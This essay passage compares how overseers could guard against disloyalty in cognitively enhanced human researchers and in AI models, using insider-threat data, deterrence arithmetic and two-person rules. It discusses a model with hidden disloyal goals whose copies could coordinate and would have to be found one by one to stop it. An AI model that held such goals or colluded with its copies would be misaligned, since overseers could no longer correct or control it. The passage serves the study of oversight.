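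*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that due process and a balancing of rights can reconcile AI rights with safety. If models did have rights, treating them fairly might be less of a burden on overseers than treating people fairly, because many of the overseers' mistakes would be reversible. Overseers could pause a suspect model immediately, keep its weights and notes, and restart it from the same point if the suspicion proved wrong, whereas a researcher who spends three years under investigation can't get those years back.

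## Safeguards that work on people and not on models

People can't get lost years back. This makes mistakes about them harmful, but it also lets overseers threaten them with losses they care about. Nobody knows how to do that reliably with a model. People also have a past that others witnessed, they differ from one another, and nobody can copy them. Organisations have relied on these facts for so long that it's easy to forget them when comparing people with software.

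### What people have to lose

Suppose an employee could gain G by selling a secret, and would lose L if her employer caught her. If q is the chance of getting caught, the sale is worthwhile for her only if

G > qL.

If a buyer offers $2 million, and losing her career and ten years of freedom would be as bad for her as losing $10 million, she will refuse whenever she thinks q, her chance of being caught, is above 20 percent. So even a mediocre detection system can deter her, and her employer doesn't need to know whether she is honest.

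Most of L exists before she takes the job. She has spent years on her training, she wants her friends to think well of her, and she may have children. A model has no salary or family. Its developers could threaten to delete or retrain it, but whether it minded would depend on its goals, which they are unsure about. Martin and Mercer point out that people can face legal penalties, while it's unclear whether an AI could be accountable in any meaningful sense. As an AI version of deterrence, they suggest deterring the outsiders who might plant or manipulate the AI.

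The things people care about also make them vulnerable to coercion. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to act together to open the vault. The robbers kidnapped both managers' families and left with £26 million. No vetting could have prevented this, because the managers were protecting people they loved.

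Deterrence probably weakens as ability rises. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, was well placed to follow the bureau's hunt for spies. According to the official report that Bunn and Sagan quote, he was motivated partly by wanting to show his intellectual superiority and by being convinced that he could "get away with it". In the example above, if greater ability cut q from 40 to 10 percent, the expected loss would fall from $4 million to $1 million. The employer would have to quadruple the penalty to make up for this, but penalties are limited because a person has only one career and one life to lose.

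An enhanced researcher might have more to lose than most people, since she would probably be well paid and admired, but that doesn't reliably keep people honest. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by an association of fraud investigators, covers 2,402 cases of people who defrauded their employers. The median loss was $50,000 when an ordinary employee was responsible and $475,000 when an owner or executive was. The larger losses don't show that executives are less honest, since they have access to more money, but these executives committed fraud despite their position.

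People also have to believe that the penalty will follow. In ACFE's cases, employers reported 54 percent of frauds to the police, and 72 percent of those reports led to a conviction, so about 39 percent of all the frauds ended in one. Some employers didn't report the fraud because they feared bad publicity. An organisation with twenty irreplaceable researchers would have an even stronger reason to deal with a crime privately.

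Some people act from conviction, and a larger penalty may not deter them. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people who committed espionage or related offences. Money was a motive for 45 percent of those who began in the 1980s but only 28 percent of those who began later, and 68 percent of the later group received no payment. A researcher who believed that humanity's future depended on her might be willing to spend ten years in prison.

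Deterrence is weakest against attempts to seize power. A successful thief can still go to prison later, but someone who used a powerful AI system to take over a country would face its courts only if the attempt failed.

### What a life history can show

By the age of 35, a job applicant has dealt with teachers, landlords, employers and former partners, few of whom cared whether she would one day work with dangerous systems. American investigators checking an applicant for a security clearance sometimes go back to the age of 18 and talk to the neighbours, according to Kelly, the retired FBI agent. An applicant's history is hard to fake, because she would have had to start pretending long before she had a reason to. Martin and Mercer find that none of the usual checks on applicants carries over directly to an AI. The nearest equivalents they suggest include its training data and its reputation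 among users.

It is hard to measure how well personnel security works, which includes vetting staff and monitoring them after they join. Eric Lang, who directed the US Defense Department's research centre on the subject, writes in *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* that more than 20 million Americans have held security clearances since the Second World War. Courts have convicted just over 200 people of spying in that time, or about one for every 100,000 clearances. That rate looks low, but some spies are never caught, and nobody knows how many there would have been without vetting. Kelly doesn't think anybody knows how well the American system works compared with others.

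All but one of the convicted spies seem to have joined the government with no intention of harming it. Their debts, grievances or divided loyalties developed later. Initial vetting may have kept hostile applicants out, or few may have applied, but it could not detect changes that had not yet happened. For decades, the government reinvestigated people with top-secret clearances only every five years and did little in between. Some of the spies said they took advantage of the gap, and a few stepped up their spying because they planned to resign before the next review.

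ACFE's fraud study can't measure how many fraudsters background checks keep out, because it could include only people who had been hired. In the study, 64 percent of employers had run a check on the person who later defrauded them, and 88 percent of those checks found nothing suspicious. This doesn't show that vetting is useless, because even if checks had kept out half of all future fraudsters, most of the others would still have had clean records. The remaining 12 percent of checks are harder to excuse, because they found a warning sign and the employer hired the person anyway. ASIS's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026) adds that 4 percent of the cases involved someone with a previous fraud conviction.

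Psychological tests might identify people who are likely to become disloyal later. In *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) considered whether the Defense Department should test all its applicants. They found good evidence that some traits, such as narcissism and a lack of empathy, are related to the risk of an insider attack. But much of the research consisted of case studies of people who had already done harm, and few people with these traits ever do any. Applicants would probably also give false answers to get the job. Baweja and colleagues called testing everyone premature and recommended starting with the most sensitive jobs.

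Even selective programmes miss some people who pose a risk. Schouten (2019), in *NC3 Insider Threats*, cites a 1991 study of an American submarine base with 1,700 nuclear weapons, where about 1,000 people had passed a reliability programme. In one year, members of this group committed two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide.

Colleagues often notice trouble that formal checks miss. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds ACFE studied, and more than half of those tips came from employees. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97 percent of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. That figure is less useful than it sounds, because it leaves out harmless employees who had also worried somebody.

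Martin and Mercer call the evidence about insiders "flimsy", and it may not improve quickly, because Lang's centre closed on 1 October 2024, according to *Personnel Security*, a page from OPA, the Pentagon office that had run it. The centre also published the studies by Herbig and by Baweja and colleagues.

An enhanced person could probably learn to give the right answers on a personality test, but she would find it much harder to change what her neighbours remember. However, somebody enhanced as an embryo might have known since she was seven that investigators would one day examine her childhood. They would also have no older generation of people like her to compare her with, and her colleagues might not know which odd behaviour was normal for her.

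### Two people who don't fail together

Organisations that can't be sure of any one person often require two people to act together. Armed forces routinely apply this rule to nuclear weapons, and Russia's nuclear guards have used a three-person rule, according to Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*.

Suppose 1 percent of people are disloyal, and one person's loyalty doesn't depend on another's. The chance that both members of a pair are disloyal is then 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Now suppose the organisation uses two copies of a model that has a 1 percent chance of being disloyal. If one copy is disloyal, the other is too, so the chance that both are disloyal is still 1 percent. The second copy helps against random errors, which vary from run to run, but not against a goal that both copies share.

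Pairs of people usually fall somewhere in between. If p is the share of people who are disloyal and r is the correlation between the two members of a pair, the chance that both are disloyal is

p² + r p(1 − p).

The first term is the chance if they are independent. The second is the extra risk from whatever they have in common.

| Correlation (r) | Chance that both are disloyal if p is 1% | Chance that the second is disloyal if the first is |
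|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 31% |
| 1 (copies of one model) | 1% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.01 doubles the risk but would be too small to notice in a group of any realistic size. A correlation of 0.1 makes the risk eleven times as high as for independent people, but still only about a ninth of the risk with two copies.

These figures assume that the researchers don't choose their own partners. In a group of twenty independent researchers, the chance that at least two are disloyal is 1.7 percent. If those two could find each other and arrange to work together, that would be the relevant figure instead of 0.01 percent. So the overseers should assign partners themselves and change them unpredictably. Looking for an accomplice is also risky, because a disloyal researcher who sounds out a colleague at random has a 99 percent chance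 of approaching someone loyal, who may report her. Two copies of a model might not need to sound each other out, because each could predict what the other would do.

Collusion is common among people caught committing fraud. In 49 percent of ACFE's cases, two or more people worked together, and the median loss was $224,000, compared with $55,000 for people acting alone. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of insider crimes in which only about 10 percent involved collusion. They also report a survey of nuclear security experts in which nobody considered a conspiracy of several insiders highly credible. But in 1998, insiders at a Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb.

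The rule also works only if the second person understands what she is approving. An enhanced researcher might persuade an honest but less able colleague that a dangerous change was harmless. Another enhanced researcher would be harder to fool, but more likely to share any flaw that enhancement had caused. The overseers could require one partner of each kind. A disloyal researcher would then have to recruit the enhanced partner and deceive the other.

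### What enhanced people might have in common

In the worst case, the flaw would come from the enhancement itself. If every clinic selected embryos with the same genetic score, any side effect of the selected variants on personality would appear throughout the generation. It might go unnoticed for decades. As Beren Millidge points out, very few people have extreme values of any trait, so studies of existing people can't show reliably what so many of these variants would do together. Clinics could reduce the correlation by using different scores, but those scores would all be based on much the same studies.

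A shared upbringing could have a similar effect. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen speculates that some very clever children suffer because school stifles them, other children bully them, and they have too few peers. He thinks this may push some of them towards ambitious projects that they can pursue alone and without permission, such as building powerful AI. He doesn't know whether this is true of 4 percent or 40 percent. His remedy is to give such children plenty of company. That might make each of them happier and safer, but twenty children raised in one programme with the same teachers and sense of mission would have more in common than twenty strangers.

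People can also turn against an organisation together because of an event that affects them all. In June 1984 the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, the holiest Sikh shrine. Officials suggested moving Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh guards to the edge of her compound. She refused, saying she could not claim to be secular if she removed people from one community. Two of the guards killed her that October. One was a long-serving favourite and the other was new, so their work histories showed little of what they had in common.

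Moving the guards might have saved her, but it would have treated many loyal men as suspects because of their religion. Overseers who impose harsh checks only on enhanced people could create the kind of grievance they fear. If the organisation announced compulsory brain scans, all twenty researchers would soon have the same complaint.

Disloyalty can also spread through personal ties. In Herbig's study, 41 percent of the offenders who began after 1989 were recruited rather than volunteering. Friends recruited 30 percent of this group and relatives 11 percent, which together is about one in six of all the post-1989 offenders. Twenty researchers who have known each other since childhood would have many such ties.

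Benson-Tilsen makes a related argument for offering enhancement widely. If only a few people have it, they may drift from everyone else's morals, or a group that already has unusual morals may take control of the technology. Enhancing millions would keep the majority strong enough to restrain such a minority. It would also give overseers more people to choose from, with different parents, schools and countries.

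### The price of independence

People differ, so twenty researchers require twenty separate investigations. Millidge suggests that cloning people and raising them in similar ways could reduce this work, though he expects chance differences in development to remain. But the more alike the clones were, the less a second clone would protect against the first.

Independence also makes it more likely that somebody in the group is disloyal. If each of twenty independent people has a 1 percent chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 18 percent. For twenty copies of a model with the same 1 percent risk, the chance is still 1 percent, but then all twenty are disloyal. The average number of disloyal workers is 0.2 in both cases. The organisation would be safer with the copies if one worker acting alone could cause a catastrophe, and safer with the independent people if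 several would have to cooperate.

In a similar debate about nuclear security, Scott Sagan pointed out that hiring more guards raises the chance that one of them is working with terrorists. Matthew Bunn agreed, but replied that a larger force has enough people to ensure that no guard is ever alone at a critical point. Differences between people therefore protect an organisation only if it prevents anyone from doing serious harm alone.

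### One person at human speed

Even a brilliant researcher has to sleep and can only be in one place at a time. A thousand copies of a model, each working around the clock at ten times human speed, would do as much in a day as one person working ordinary hours does in about 120 years. A week's delay in noticing a problem therefore matters far more with the copies. Arresting a disloyal researcher stops her completely, but to stop a model, its developers have to find every copy.

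But overseers have often needed much more than a week to catch people. The typical fraud in ACFE's study lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and frauds by owners and executives lasted 23. Among Herbig's offenders, 37 percent of those who began before 1980 spied for at least five years, compared with 18 percent of those who began after 1989. Detection may have improved, but some long-serving spies from the later period may still be undetected.

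Enhanced people would get more done in an hour than others, but each would still have only one brain, which would limit how much thinking they could do. They could get around this limit by directing AI agents. A researcher with a thousand obedient copies of a model would combine her own judgement with the models' speed and numbers, and overseers who vetted only her would miss most of what she could do. How well the limit works as a safeguard therefore depends on how much computing power she can use without anyone else's approval.

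### Starting with human values

For supporters of enhancement, the most important difference is that people already have human values. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humans are "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs aren't. The cleverest people alive have the same basic social motives as everyone else, and modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same kind of brain and emotions. An AI might be very different inside even if it sounds like us.

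Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people might be able to notice when they were fooling themselves, and so know whether a plan for aligning AI would work.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that any group creating a superintelligence might pursue its own interests, and that it's reasonable to worry about a power grab. They expect these problems to be manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives.

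Each condition fits some methods of enhancement better than others. An organisation could choose altruistic adults for an implant, but an embryo has no record of altruism. With embryos, the organisation could only wait until the children grew up and give access to those who had turned out well. Slow enhancement would let doctors raise an adult's ability a little, watch for changes in character, and stop if they saw any. With embryos, each step would take about twenty years, and nobody could undo it in the children already born. The third condition would be hard to meet with any method, because the institution would have to keep enforcing its rules on the people it most depended on.

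Millidge mainly objects that a human brain has never guaranteed good values, since clever sociopaths already exist. Good teaching doesn't guarantee them either, because children often recognise a lesson as propaganda and learn the opposite. He expects parents and clinics to select for kindness as well as intelligence, but they would know as little about how genes affect kindness at the extremes as they would about any other trait. He also notes that most past societies would consider ours a moral decline, so he sees no reason to expect enhanced people to keep our current values.

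Yudkowsky and Soares mean modest gains, while Millidge discusses IQs of 300 or more and millions of births a year. His point about the extremes is much stronger against his own scenario than against theirs. But his point about sociopaths applies at any level of ability, including the present one, and people who share a type of brain can still be very good or very dishonest. So the argument from human values gives good reason to expect that most modestly enhanced people would be decent, but an organisation would still need vetting and the two-person rule because the argument can't show that any particular person is decent.

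The hardest part to judge is whether human values weaken as ability rises. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that greater intelligence would help people see through their own excuses, but it might instead help them invent more convincing ones. Millidge grants that the first enhanced children would provide some evidence, because others could watch them grow up for 10 to 20 years before they gained much influence. But those years would mostly show how they behaved before they had any power.
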